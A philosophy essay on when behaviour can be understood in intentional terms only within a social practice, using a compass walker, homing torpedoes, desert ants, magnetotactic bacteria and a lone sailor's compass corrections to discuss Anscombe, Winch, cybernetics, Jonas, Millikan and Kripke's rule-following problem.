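# Compass users and ships' crews: when behaviour can be understood in intentional terms only within a social practice

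## What it means to understand behaviour in intentional terms

To understand behaviour in intentional terms is to describe it by what the agent means to do and why. Philosophers of action call this an intentional description. An old question is which of these descriptions depend on other people. Some seem to require only an individual and her surroundings, as when a woman grabs a branch to steady herself. Others seem to require a group with rules, roles and shared ways of doing things, since nobody can cast a vote where there are no elections. Navigation is a useful case for drawing the line, because one person with an instrument can navigate, and so can a ship's crew with ranks, charts and standing orders.

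A man is walking alone across a moor with a compass in his hand. At least four things are true of him: he is moving his legs, he is going west, he is keeping a heading of 270 degrees, and he is surveying a parish boundary. A heading is the direction in which a walker or vessel points, measured in degrees clockwise from north, so 270 is due west. A parish is the smallest unit of local government in England, and its council has asked him to check an old line of marker stones against the map.

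The man is doing one thing, and all four descriptions fit it, whereas he would be doing two things if he whistled while he walked. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) built her account of action on this observation in *Intention*. She held that an action is intentional under some of its descriptions and not under others. In one of her examples, reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man is sawing a plank. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith, yet sawing Smith's plank is not a separate action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

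The walker's action also has descriptions that he doesn't know are true of it. For example, he may be heading straight for a bull that the slope hides from him. Anscombe used a question to pick out the intentional descriptions: an action is intentional if a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it. If someone asks the man why he is walking towards the bull, he will say that he did not know he was. The question therefore does not apply, and he is not walking towards the bull intentionally. The test also excludes involuntary movements, such as the jerk of a limb as someone falls asleep. The question does still apply when the answer is "For no particular reason"; someone who kicks a stone for no particular reason has kicked it intentionally. The difficulty, which Anscombe admitted, is to specify the right sense of "Why?" without circularity. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled"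 also answers a why-question, but it gives a cause rather than a reason for acting.

Repeating the question "Why?" puts the descriptions of what the walker is doing in order. He is moving his legs because he is going west, he is going west because the boundary runs on 270 degrees and he is keeping to it, and he is keeping to it because he is surveying. Anscombe explained this ordering using the example of a man who moves his arm up and down, pumps water, refills a house's supply and thereby poisons the people in it. Each description after the first gives an intention with which he does what the previous one describes. The series can also end earlier. If the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job of pumping, then by Anscombe's criterion he does not poison the household intentionally, though she went on to ask how far anyone can settle his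 intentions just by announcing them. A hired hand told to walk on 270, with no interest in parishes, would likewise keep to the heading intentionally, but only his employer would intend the surveying.

An intentional description also sets a standard that the behaviour can fail to meet. Anscombe compared a man who shops from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Similarly, when the walker on the moor drifts to 262 degrees while meaning to keep to 270, the mistake is in his walking, whereas an observer who logs him at 270 has recorded his heading incorrectly.

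### Purposes, practices and Winch's thesis

Purposive behaviour is behaviour directed at an outcome and adjusted to reach it, whether or not the agent could state a reason. Many creatures behave this way but could never answer the question "Why?". In *Understanding social action*, the philosopher Martin Hollis gives the example of his cat, who may believe that she will get food by leading him to the cupboard where he keeps it. Hollis accepts that animal behaviour often has goals and displays feelings, but in his view animals lack a conscious stock of conventions and symbols to draw on. Anscombe also discussed intention in animals. She held that calling an action intentional relates to a form of description and does not pick out an extra feature present when the action occurs. Going west is purposive in the sense defined above, and a man who has lost his compass can still do it by keeping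 the evening sun in his face.

Other descriptions of behaviour involve much more. Anscombe compared "the stove is burning" with "the man is paying his gas bill" and remarked on how enormously complex paying the bill appears. Much of that complexity lies outside the man, in a gas company, a currency and a law of debt. Paying a bill belongs to a social practice, an activity sustained by a group whose members learn standards for doing it correctly and hold one another to them. Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, gave a fuller definition in her *HLA Hart Memorial Lecture 2022*. She defined practices as patterns of learned behaviour that enable the members of a group to coordinate over resources, meaning anything they take to have positive or negative value. Members can coordinate because they respond to one another and to the resource, and interpret both through shared meanings. Parish boundaries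 fit this definition well enough, with land as the resource.

Both definitions deliberately leave out rules. John Rawls, in a 1955 paper, defined a practice as an activity specified by a system of rules, which participants know and recognise as defining it. Just (2024), in *From Observable Regularities to Rule-Governed Practices*, objects that this suits chess and traffic law much better than it suits shopping. Moving a rook diagonally is always incorrect, but leaving a shop without saying goodbye is rude only on some occasions, and shoppers need no explicit rule to tell which. Haslanger (2018), in *What is a Social Practice?*, also avoids saying that members of a community "follow" a rule, and wants the information processing involved to be something dogs can do.

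Peter Winch made the boldest claim for rules in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), which applied Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to the study of society. Hollis quotes its central thesis, "All behaviour which is meaningful is *eo ipso* [by that very fact] rule-governed", and illustrates it with monks who tie their habits with a rope ending in three knots, for poverty, chastity and obedience. An outsider cannot understand the knots without knowing about the vows, or the vows without knowing what the order believes about a spiritual world. Winch also argued that rules are social. Someone who follows a rule must be able to get it wrong, and a person in complete isolation cannot establish a standard to fall short of, because only contact with other people provides an outside check. If both claims are right, what a person does has meaning only against the background of a society.

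Pettit (2000), in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, finds the book's claims about understanding individual human beings persuasive but thinks none of its claims about societies and their institutions is well established. Just criticises the part about rules, using an example from the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi. Jaeggi imagines that she always walks without stepping on the lines between paving stones. If she steps on a line one day, she has done something unusual but not wrong. If she had made it a rule to avoid the lines, she would have broken it. Just replies that violating a rule certainly requires a rule, but that it does not follow that every requirement on behaviour is a rule. The example is also awkward for Winch because Jaeggi's rule looks like hers alone, and no one else holds her to it. A defender of Winch would answer that she grew up among people who taught her what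 a rule is. That may well be true, but it concerns her upbringing, not what avoiding the lines consists in.

### Causal, constitutive and interpretive dependence

The sentence "this behaviour depends on a practice" can mean three quite different things. It can be a causal claim that the agent needed other people to learn the activity. It can be a constitutive claim that the action could not exist, under that description, without the practice. Or it can be an interpretive claim that an observer needs to know the practice to recognise the action.

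MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kinds of Social Construction* (2014), course notes drawing on Haslanger and Ron Mallon, defines causal and constitutive construction. Something is causally constructed as an F if social factors play a significant role in causing it to have the features that make it count as an F. It is constitutively constructed as an F if we must refer to social relations to define what it is to be an F. Landlords and professors are constitutively constructed. The notes deal with people and things, but the definitions can be applied fairly easily to actions.

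Clot-Goudard (2024) makes the best case for the interpretive claim in *Understanding Others, Conceptual Know-How and Social World*. He thinks that we mostly just see what people are doing, because we have learned the same activities, whereas many philosophers think that we understand others by inferring or simulating their hidden mental states. He quotes Anscombe's remark that anyone grown to the age of reason "in the same world" would know at once that she was sitting in a chair writing. Hollis gives the example of an outsider, a visiting Martian who watches someone shift a small piece of wood across a squared surface and will not know that a pawn has moved.

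The example of the walker shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false. Suppose his uncle taught him to use a compass, which was made in a factory. His going west then has a thoroughly social history, but going west is not social by definition, since foxes do it too. Hollis reports a similar observation by the sociologist Max Weber. People who put up umbrellas in the rain are using social objects, but they are not engaged in social action if each takes account only of the weather. Cyclists entering traffic are engaged in social action. The walker checking his compass is more like the people with umbrellas than like the cyclists.

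Constitutive dependence can also occur without any learning. If a two-year-old walks past the marker stones, she has left the parish. No one could explain what leaving a parish is without mentioning the people who maintain parishes, but the child has learned nothing about them and does not leave intentionally. Constitutive dependence and learning are harder to separate when the description is intentional, because a man who intends to survey a parish boundary must have heard of parishes from somebody.

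Suppose a walker heading for a footbridge steers a little to the right of it, so that when he reaches the stream he will know to turn left. Walkers call this aiming off and teach it to one another. A spectator who doesn't know the technique will think he cannot keep to a course. The spectator needs to know the practice to understand what the walker is doing, but the walker may not need the practice to aim off, because anyone who had missed enough bridges might work out the technique alone.

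Clot-Goudard treats the interpretive and constitutive claims as one when he says that the concepts by which we recognise an action also "structure the action itself". This is fair for writing, his main example, because tracing shapes that look like letters is not yet writing. A person who can tell the difference has had a good deal of schooling in what writing is for. But the argument depends on what writing is, so it does not apply to every action that would baffle an outsider.

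### The removal test

One way to apply the constitutive question to a particular case is to imagine other people absent and ask which descriptions of the behaviour remain true. This removal test has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, nobody is there now to watch, help or answer, but the agent's past is unchanged. In the strong version, there have never been other people in the agent's life, including parents, teachers and neighbours. The test has to set aside how such a person survived infancy.

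The weak version changes nothing for the walker, who was already alone on the moor. He is moving his legs, going west and keeping a compass heading of 270. He is even surveying the parish boundary, though this depends on the councillors who want the survey and the neighbours who will abide by it. They are out of sight but still exist. If they vanished for good, he could pace out the old line just as carefully, but there would no longer be a parish for it to bound.

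Under the strong version, the description "moving his legs" still applies. So does "going west", at least as purposive behaviour, since a man who had never met anyone could head for the setting sun and return to his line after going round a bog. It is less certain that he would be going west intentionally in Anscombe's sense, because he would have no language in which to answer "Why?", and Hollis mentions the view that all private thought and individual action presuppose a shared language. "Surveying a parish boundary" no longer applies. A parish, like checkmate, exists only through the rules that create it, so somebody who covered the same ground in a world without parishes would only be walking.

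That leaves the heading of 270 degrees, over which people disagree. The man's body would point that way whatever his history, and so might a fallen tree. But to keep a heading of 270, and so to be capable of being eight degrees out, he has to treat 270 as the figure he is trying to match, and degrees are units of measurement. In a 1976 paper that Clot-Goudard quotes, Anscombe thought it plausible that we would have no concept of length apart from some activity of measuring, and the same presumably goes for angles. She did not say in that passage how many people measuring takes. Suppose that someone who has always lived alone finds a compass on a beach, scratches 360 marks round its rim and steers every day by the 270th. It is natural to say that he has a standard and sometimes misses it. Winch would have said that he has none, because with nobody to check him there is no difference between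 using the mark correctly and thinking that he does. Whether Winch was right is central to the long dispute over Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule.

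## A compass needle, a homing torpedo and a desert ant

The needle of the walker's compass also holds a direction, settling towards magnetic north when he stands still. A torpedo homing on the sound of a ship and a desert ant running back to its nest hold a direction too. People made the needle and the torpedo, but none of the three takes part in a social practice, so if any of them has an aim, the aim must have another source. Engineers and philosophers have disagreed since the Second World War about whether such things have aims.

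### Classifying behaviour by energy and feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow proposed to settle the matter by looking only at a thing's output, meaning the changes it produces in its surroundings, and at how that output relates to its input, the outside events that change the thing. They set aside its inner structure. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as the narrowing of a gap between the current state and an intended one. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, grew out of the 1943 paper. Its name comes from the Greek for steersmanship,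 as Gary Cziko notes in his chapter *The Engineering of Purpose*.

The classification divides behaviour in steps, and the first step concerns the source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy in its output. It is passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as when someone throws a stone, or stays outside the object throughout, as when a bird soars on a rising current of air. Only active behaviour can count as purposeful. The paper does not discuss compass needles, but this first step is enough to exclude their behaviour from the purposeful kind. If the walker brings his penknife close to the compass, the needle swings aside, and when he takes the knife away, it swings back. The energy for the return comes from the needle having been pulled out of line with the Earth's magnetic field. The needle has no energy supply of its own, so its behaviour is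 passive.

In every other respect the needle looks like something that corrects its own errors. The field exerts a turning force on it equal to *mB* sin *θ*, where *m* is the strength of the needle's magnetism, *B* is the horizontal strength of the field and *θ* is the angle between the needle and magnetic north. The force always acts to reduce *θ*, disappears when *θ* is zero, and for small angles is roughly proportional to the error. Makers fill compasses with liquid to keep the needle from swinging back and forth past north.

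*The Engineering of Purpose* describes a device that makes the energy fork look even more doubtful. Eighteenth-century millwrights in England and Scotland used a fantail, a small wheel of vanes set at right angles to a windmill's sails, to keep the sails facing the wind. When the wind shifts, it spins the vanes, which drive gears that turn the top of the mill until the sails face the wind again and the fantail stops. Cziko counts this as feedback control, but all the energy comes from the wind, so the fantail is as passive as the needle by the 1943 definition. A battery and a motor would make it active, but it is hard to see why they should give the mill a purpose it lacked before.

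The second fork divides active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague. They tied purpose to voluntary action, saying that a person who raises a glass of water to her mouth selects a purpose and the muscle contractions follow. They also denied that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal, a clock is useful but its movement is not directed to a final condition, and a gun can be fired at random. But they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

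The torpedo is distinctive because it uses negative feedback, control in which the gap between the actual and the required state is used to reduce that gap. An acoustic torpedo of the 1940s carried underwater microphones on both sides of its body. If the ship's propellers sounded louder on the left, the rudder turned the torpedo left until the two sides matched. A snake can't correct its strike at a frog in this way, because the strike is over before a signal from the frog could alter it. The paper therefore puts the strike in a separate class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, and reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour corrected along the way by signals from the goal. Philosophers had long distrusted teleology because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. The new definition doesn't require this, since the torpedo turns in response to sound that is arriving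 now.

The classification also separates predictive behaviour from non-predictive behaviour. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. A torpedo that always points at the noise is non-predictive, like the amoeba. Comparing animals with machines also led the three men to a medical hypothesis, that the main job of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is to control feedback in purposeful movement. A machine that overcorrects will swing further and further to either side of its target, and patients with damage to the cerebellum do something very similar when they try to bring a glass to their lips. This gave physiologists a good reason to classify behaviour in this way, whatever the classification implied about torpedoes.

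Most torpedoes of the period, however, could not detect a ship. A gyroscope held them to a course set before firing, and the crew firing them had to predict where the ship would be when the torpedo arrived. Such a torpedo has feedback if its goal is the course, because the rudder corrects any drift, but not if its goal is the ship, because it runs straight on when the ship turns away. An observer therefore has to decide what the goal is before placing the torpedo in the classification.

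### Taylor's objection

The American philosopher Richard Taylor suspected that we cannot pick out the goal of any inanimate thing without tacitly relying on what people want from it. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) first objected that the definitions were too broad. "Behaviour" meant any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a still object behaves if other things move around it. The definition of a goal was just as broad. It covered the place where a roulette wheel with a hidden weight tends to stop. It also covered a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve, because the clock has reached a definite correlation in time with another event, though nobody supposes that it was aiming for midnight.

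Requiring negative feedback rules out the clock, which would have stopped at the same moment whatever the date. The torpedo is a harder case. In 1943 the Allies began towing noisemakers behind their ships, and German acoustic torpedoes went after the noisemakers. If their goal was the loudest source of propeller-like noise, they reached it. The mechanism works to equalise the sound at its microphones, and it does that equally well whether the sound comes from a ship or a decoy. We call chasing the decoy a mistake because the German navy wanted to sink ships.

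Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* with the example of a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. They answered that purpose has to be recognisable from the act, without speculation about the structure of whatever is acting. They also rebuked Taylor for attacking their account of purpose without offering one of his own.

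The example persuades partly because its description already includes the purpose. A driver who wanted to return the man's wallet might follow him through the same turns and differ only in braking at the end. Somebody could ask a human driver Anscombe's question "Why?" before the end and get an answer, but if the car were automatic, they would have to ask whoever set the controls. Rosenblueth and Wiener could fairly reply that drivers lie and that we often trust their behaviour over their answers. But treating behaviour as evidence of a purpose does not show that the purpose consists in the behaviour.

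Taylor accepted the criticism and gave a definition in a rejoinder published the same year. An agent behaves purposively when it desires something that is not yet the case, believes that a certain course of behaviour will bring it about, and behaves that way as a result. The belief can be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also noted that an agent doesn't have to observe its own behaviour to know its purpose. Anscombe would make a similar point about intention seven years later.

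His definition also covers goals that don't exist. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry pointed out in 1918 that someone can hunt for a pin where there is no pin, so there is no object for the hunter's movements to be correlated with. On his definition, the hunter needs only a desire for a pin and a belief that one may be under the sofa. But the definition helps little with creatures that cannot tell us what they want. If a man can believe things about a chair that he has never thought about, it is not obvious why an ant could not believe things about its nest. And saying that the torpedo has no beliefs or desires only restates the disagreement with Rosenblueth and Wiener.

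### Having a purpose and serving one

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas tried to explain what the torpedo lacks. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953) he distinguished having a purpose from serving one. A thing has a purpose if the aim is its own, and serves a purpose if someone else uses it for their own aim, as they would a hammer or a clock. Jonas accused the cyberneticists of treating a machine that serves a purpose especially well as if it had one.

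His argument starts from a contrast between attraction and steering. If a powerful magnet dragged a torpedo into a ship's hull, the torpedo would be no more purposive than a falling stone. A homing torpedo is different because the ship provides only a signal, and the torpedo's own motor and rudder propel and steer it. This gives a better reason than energy alone for distinguishing active from passive behaviour, since the signal guides a movement that it does not power. It also makes the homing torpedo look as though somebody is steering it.

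Jonas therefore imagined a human pilot guiding the torpedo. The purpose is then the pilot's, and the torpedo is his instrument for carrying it out. If a device connecting the sensors to the rudder replaces the pilot, it does everything he did to keep the torpedo on target. Jonas held that the device still has no purpose of its own, and that the pilot's purpose could not pass to the torpedo as a whole merely because one part had replaced another. There is also a commander, who wants the ship sunk. The pilot may not care about the ship and may be steering only because he was told to. The torpedo serves the commander's purpose whether a pilot or a device steers it.

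Jonas assumes what he needed to prove when he replaces the pilot. Rosenblueth and Wiener had made the same substitution in the car and concluded that nothing important changes, whereas Jonas concluded that removing the pilot removes the purpose. His story supports this only if we already accept that the device has no purpose. Adding the commander does not help, because something can serve another's purposes and still have its own, as a sheepdog or a conscript does.

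But Jonas had a further premise that makes the argument valid. An organism has to keep taking in matter and energy to go on existing, whereas a machine exists whether it is running or switched off. Living things therefore have needs, and for Jonas an outcome matters to the creature pursuing it because the creature has needs. The torpedo loses nothing if it misses the ship, and is destroyed if it hits. The argument therefore depends on whether having a purpose of one's own requires having a need. If it does, neither the torpedo nor the device in the pilot's seat has a purpose of its own.

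Jonas defended the connection by appealing to experience. He thought that we recognise life in other things because we are alive ourselves, and that a disembodied observer who knew all of physics would see only matter in motion and never notice that some of it was alive. In *Projection or encounter*, Hverven and Netland (2021) find other arguments for the connection in his work. One is that natural science gave up purposes as a matter of method, which does not prove that there are none. Another is that evolution makes it implausible that purposes first appeared in human beings. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward have objected that an argument which starts from human experience and extends it to all of life is anthropomorphic, and so a poor foundation for a science of the mind.

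Need can also be explained without the appeal to experience. In *Naturalized Teleology*, Sachs (2023) agrees with Jonas about cybernetics but thinks that theoretical biology can now explain what needs are. He draws on the biologists and philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who describe an organism as a set of parts that maintain one another. A cell's membrane keeps in the chemistry that rebuilds the membrane, and the cell lasts only as long as it can draw energy from outside. A candle flame does something similar when it melts the wax that feeds it, but it does not make the candle. In the torpedo, the loop from microphone to rudder carries information around parts that would last just as well without it. On this account, feedback can be circular in the way the cyberneticists described without involving need.

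Honeybees show that the criterion must be stated carefully. A worker that stings a mammal usually tears out part of her own abdomen and dies, much as a torpedo is destroyed when it hits its target. Her sting is plainly directed at something, but it does not meet a need of hers. One could say that it meets a need of the colony, or that purposes belong to creatures with needs even when a particular act works against those needs. The second answer is simpler, and it allows Jonas to attribute purposes to the bee but not to the torpedo.

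### How a desert ant finds its nest

*Cataglyphis fortis*, an ant of the North African salt pans, meets Jonas's criterion without any such adjustment. A forager leaves the nest in the heat of the day to look for dead insects, and she will overheat or dry out if she doesn't get back. The ground is nearly featureless and she lays no scent trail. Rüdiger Wehner and his colleagues recorded one forager that wandered for about 600 metres before finding food and then ran home along a nearly straight path of about 140 metres.

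She does this by path integration, keeping a running total of the directions and distances she has travelled. If she goes 30 metres north and then 40 metres east, the nest is 50 metres away, since 30² + 40² = 50², on a bearing of about 233 degrees. A bearing is the direction of an object, measured in the same way as a heading. However many legs she travels, reversing the total eastward and total northward distances gives the straight line home. Sailors call the equivalent procedure dead reckoning.

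The ant uses the sky to tell direction. In 1911 Felix Santschi, a Swiss doctor living in Tunisia, shaded homing ants from the sun and used a mirror to shine it on them from the opposite side, and ants ran the other way. Later experiments showed that *Cataglyphis* also uses the polarisation of skylight. Light scattered by the atmosphere vibrates mostly in one plane, and the pattern of these planes across the sky depends on where the sun is. Cells along the upper rim of the ant's eyes are sensitive to this pattern, so the ant can tell direction from a patch of blue sky when the sun is hidden.

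Displacement experiments show that the nest does not draw the ant in. Researchers let an ant walk from the nest to a feeder, pick her up as she is about to go home, and release her on open ground some distance away. She runs in the direction and for roughly the distance that would have taken her home from the feeder. Then she searches in widening loops centred on a spot where there is no nest. Ants kept in a dark container for several hours before their release still set off in the same direction.

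The ant's calculation of its way home is slightly inaccurate. Müller and Wehner (1988) made ants walk out through channels with two straight legs joined at a known angle. When the ants headed home across open ground, their courses were off by small amounts that depended on that angle. A method close to averaging the directions walked would produce this pattern of errors, whereas the true vector addition a human navigator does would not. The cruder method works well enough for the ants because they turn left about as much as right on ordinary foraging trips.

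Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf (2006) changed the length of ants' legs to find out how ants measure distance. They trained ants to walk along a channel from the nest to a feeder 10 metres away and caught them there. They glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs down to stumps. They then released all the ants in a parallel channel, with food to carry home, and noted where each one began to search for the nest. Ants with normal legs began after 10.2 metres, ants on stilts after 15.3 and ants on stumps after 5.75. After the altered ants had been back in the nest and walked out to the feeder on their new legs, both groups searched at a little over 10 metres. An ant evidently measures distance with something like a step counter, and misjudges the distance home if its steps change length between the trip out and the trip back.

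These results fit awkwardly into the 1943 classification. While a displaced ant is running, her sky compass corrects her heading, as a gyroscope does for a torpedo that cannot detect the ship, but no signal from the nest corrects her course. If the nest is her goal, her run belongs with the snake's strike, and a torpedo that homes on propeller noise is more "teleological" than she is. She is also like Perry's pin-hunter. She searches carefully around the place where the nest would be if nobody had moved her, so her goal cannot be a correlation with anything that is there, yet her search makes little sense except as a search for the nest.

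Taylor's worry about covertly relying on human purposes seems much weaker for the ant than for the torpedo. No person wants the ant to get home, though the ant herself may. When she starts searching at 15.3 metres on her stilts, we call it an overshoot because of what she needs and what she would do if she found the entrance, not because of any standard set by the experimenters who fitted the stilts.

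Path integration alone, however, does not give anything a need. In 2019 Julien Dupeyroux and colleagues in Marseille described AntBot, a six-legged robot that takes its direction from polarised skylight and estimates distance partly by counting its strides. It could walk a winding route outdoors and return to its starting point with an error of around one per cent of the distance covered. AntBot does what the ant does, but if it failed to get back, it would stand still until someone picked it up. Anyone who defines purpose by feedback should treat the robot and the ant alike, whereas anyone who agrees with Jonas will say that the robot only serves a purpose, while the ant has one of its own.

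### What a bacterium's compass represents

In 1975 the microbiologist Richard Blakemore described bacteria from marsh mud in Massachusetts that swam persistently towards magnetic north. Each contains a chain of tiny magnetic crystals, called magnetosomes, which aligns the cell with the Earth's field. The cell turns as passively as a compass needle, and dead cells line up too, but a living cell also swims with its flagella. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down into the ground, so a bacterium that follows it north also swims downwards, away from oxygen-rich surface water that can harm it.

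The philosopher Fred Dretske used these bacteria in *Misrepresentation* (1986) to ask how a simple creature could get something wrong. If a bar magnet leads a northern bacterium up to the surface, or someone moves the bacterium to the southern hemisphere, it will swim towards the oxygen and may die. One can say that its compass misrepresented the direction of safe water, or that the compass had only to show the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case it made no mistake and the bacterium was unlucky in its surroundings. The decoy raised the same question about whether the torpedo's guidance had to indicate the ship or only the noise. Dretske doubted that anything in so simple a creature could settle which reading is right. He thought determinate error might require an animal that can learn to recognise the same thing through several different signs.

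Ruth Millikan objected that Dretske looked at how a signal is produced when he should have looked at how it is used. She holds that a biological feature has a function if it exists today because of something it did that helped the creature's ancestors survive and reproduce. The heart's function is to pump blood, although it also makes a noise. *Biosemantics* (1989) applies this idea to the parts of a creature that use a signal, which Millikan called its consumers. On her account, a signal represents whatever must be the case for its consumers to do their job in the way that explains why they exist. The bacterium's swimming apparatus needs the magnetic pull to be towards water with little oxygen, not towards magnetic north, because following the pull kept the bacterium's ancestors alive only when it led to such water. The magnetosome therefore represents the direction of water with little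 oxygen, and it misrepresents that direction near a bar magnet.

On Millikan's answer, the ant's running total represents where the nest is, because the legs that act on it have kept ants alive only by taking them to their nests. An ant that has been displaced or has just been given stilts therefore misrepresents the position of her nest. The torpedo that chases a noisemaker has also gone wrong on this view, but its microphones get their function from their designers' intentions, and without those designers there would be no standard by which it had gone wrong.

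The bacteria have since turned out to be less simple than the philosophers assumed. Many also sense oxygen directly, and use the magnetic field mainly to reduce a three-dimensional search to a single line. In 2006 Sheri Simmons, Dennis Bazylinski and Katrina Edwards reported bacteria in the northern hemisphere that swim towards magnetic south when oxygen levels are high, against the usual pattern. If the cell combines two sources of information, it is less obvious that the magnetosome alone represents the direction of good water. Millikan's method still applies, but it needs a more accurate account of what the swimming apparatus does with each signal.

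A deeper objection is to her method's reliance on history. If a bacterium exactly like the others came together by chance this morning, it would have no ancestors, and Millikan would have to say that its magnetosome has no function and represents nothing, although it would swim away from oxygen just as well. Supporters of the organisational account that Sachs defends make a related objection: natural selection can act only on organisms that already keep themselves going, so it can explain why a useful part spread but not why anything is useful to an organism at all. This suggests that Millikan needs something like Jonas's notion of need to say what the magnetosome was good for, though it doesn't challenge her explanation of the magnetosome's origin.

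### Directedness without content

Daniel Hutto, Erik Myin and Glenda Satne accept much of Millikan's biology but reject her conclusion that the bacterium represents anything. Hutto and Myin argue in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) that one thing can vary reliably with another without having content, by which they mean a specification of how things are that can be true or false. Tree rings, for example, vary with the age of the tree but have no content. Natural selection explains why the bacterium responds to low-oxygen water, and gives us a reason to say that its response has misfired near a magnet. In their view, this makes the bacterium directed at the water, but it doesn't represent the water *as* anything.

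Hutto and Satne, in *The Natural Origins of Content* (2015), call this basic directedness "Ur-intentionality". They think that contentful thought came later, with social practices in which people use public symbols and correct one another's use of them. On this view, an ant could be directed at its nest without thinking that the nest is 50 metres away. If they are right, behaviour needs a social practice when it involves claims that can be true or false, but not when it can only succeed or fail in the simpler way that an ant's does.

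The ant's running total is the best evidence against them. The psychologist Charles Gallistel has long argued that path integration requires an animal to store quantities in memory and calculate with them. The stilts experiment fits this well, because the ants carried a stored distance into a new situation rather than simply responding badly to something in front of them. The experimenters could predict from the length of the legs how wrong that distance would be. It is hard to describe what the ant stored without saying how far away it took the nest to be. A stored distance that can be five metres out looks a good deal like content that can be false, and ants acquire it without anybody correcting them.

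Hutto and his co-authors can reply that the distance appears in the scientists' description and need not appear in the ant. A step counter in the ant's nervous system might control how long she runs without stating anything, as the setting on an oven timer controls how long the oven runs. This is a fair reply to the claim that ants have thoughts in the sense that people do, but it is less convincing as an account of path integration, because an oven timer does not combine its setting with a direction and update both at every turn. Part of the disagreement is over how much the word "content" should cover, which no experiment on ants will settle. But even on Gallistel's view, an ant that sets off for a nest on a bearing of 233 degrees can be mistaken only about where the nest is, because she has no scale of degrees from which to misread the number.

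## A person alone with a compass

A navigator, unlike an ant, has a scale of degrees and can misread it. She can also read it correctly and still go wrong, because a compass heading needs two corrections before she can use it on a chart. Suppose a woman is sailing alone in a small boat and steering 250 degrees by her compass. The engine and other iron on board pull the needle slightly away from magnetic north. Sailors call this error deviation and list it on a card, because it changes with the boat's heading. Her card gives 3 degrees east for this heading. Magnetic north also differs from true north, the direction of the geographic pole. The angle between them, called variation, changes from place to place, and her chart gives it as 12 degrees west.

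Each correction changes the line from which she measures. The needle points 3 degrees clockwise of magnetic north, so a heading of 250 from the needle is 253 from magnetic north. Magnetic north is 12 degrees anticlockwise of true north, so the same heading is 241 from true north. To turn a compass heading into a true one, she adds easterly corrections and subtracts westerly ones: 250 + 3 − 12 = 241. If she adds the variation by mistake, she gets 265 and believes she is sailing almost due west when the boat is going well to the south of west. After 10 nautical miles, this error of 24 degrees puts her 2 × 10 × sin 12°, or about 4.2 nautical miles, from where she thinks she is.

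### What a missed island exposes

Suppose she chose this course to reach a low island 10 miles away on a true bearing of 265 degrees, and haze has cut visibility to two miles. She passes about four miles south of the island and never sees it. Her belief about where the boat is heading is false, and it would be false even if everyone else on Earth had died that morning.

She cannot tell from the miss alone which of her beliefs was wrong. A current running roughly south at two knots would have carried her just as far off course over a two-hour passage, and the chart might show the island in the wrong place. To find the mistake in her arithmetic, she has to check what she did against what she should have done.

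What she should have done depends partly on other people. Dividing the circle into 360 degrees is a convention (French surveyors have often used 400 divisions), and so is measuring from the geographic pole and calling the result "true". The angle between true and magnetic north exists whether or not anyone measures it, but chartmakers label it "12 west" because they record the side on which magnetic north lies. If they recorded the side on which true north lies, the same angle would be "12 east", sailors would subtract easterly variation, and they would find the same islands. Convention determines whether "west" means add or subtract, but whether the answer will bring her to the island depends on the Earth's magnetic field.

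### Which rule the navigator follows

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what makes a rule require one thing rather than another in a new case. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he compared a rule to a signpost, and Lane (2017), in *Excursus on Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, traces the problem to this comparison. A walker could follow a signpost in the direction of its finger or the opposite way, and nothing in the signpost itself rules out either. Someone could explain how to read it, but the explanation would consist of more signs, which the walker could also misread.

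The American philosopher Saul Kripke made this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who adds 57 and 68 for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic asks how this person knows that he has not always used "plus" for a function that agrees with addition in every sum he has done before but gives 5 in this one.

Suppose the navigator has sailed only where the variation was 11 degrees west or less, and has always subtracted it. Today, for the first time, it is 12. The sceptic suggests that her rule all along was to subtract westerly variation up to 11 degrees and add it from 12 degrees upwards. Blackburn (1984) calls such rules "bent" in *The Individual Strikes Back*. Every correction in her old logbooks fits the bent rule as well as the ordinary one, and by the bent rule 265 is the right answer today.

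She might reply that she learned a rhyme, "Variation west, compass best", in which "best" means the larger number. The sceptic will ask what she meant by "west" in the rhyme, and whether it covered a variation of 12 degrees. He can question the words of her next answer in the same way. He wants a fact that would determine which of the two rules she was following, and Kripke thought there was no such fact. *Community Rules* (Kloeg, 2013) stresses that the difficulty is not that we know too little about such a person's mental life.

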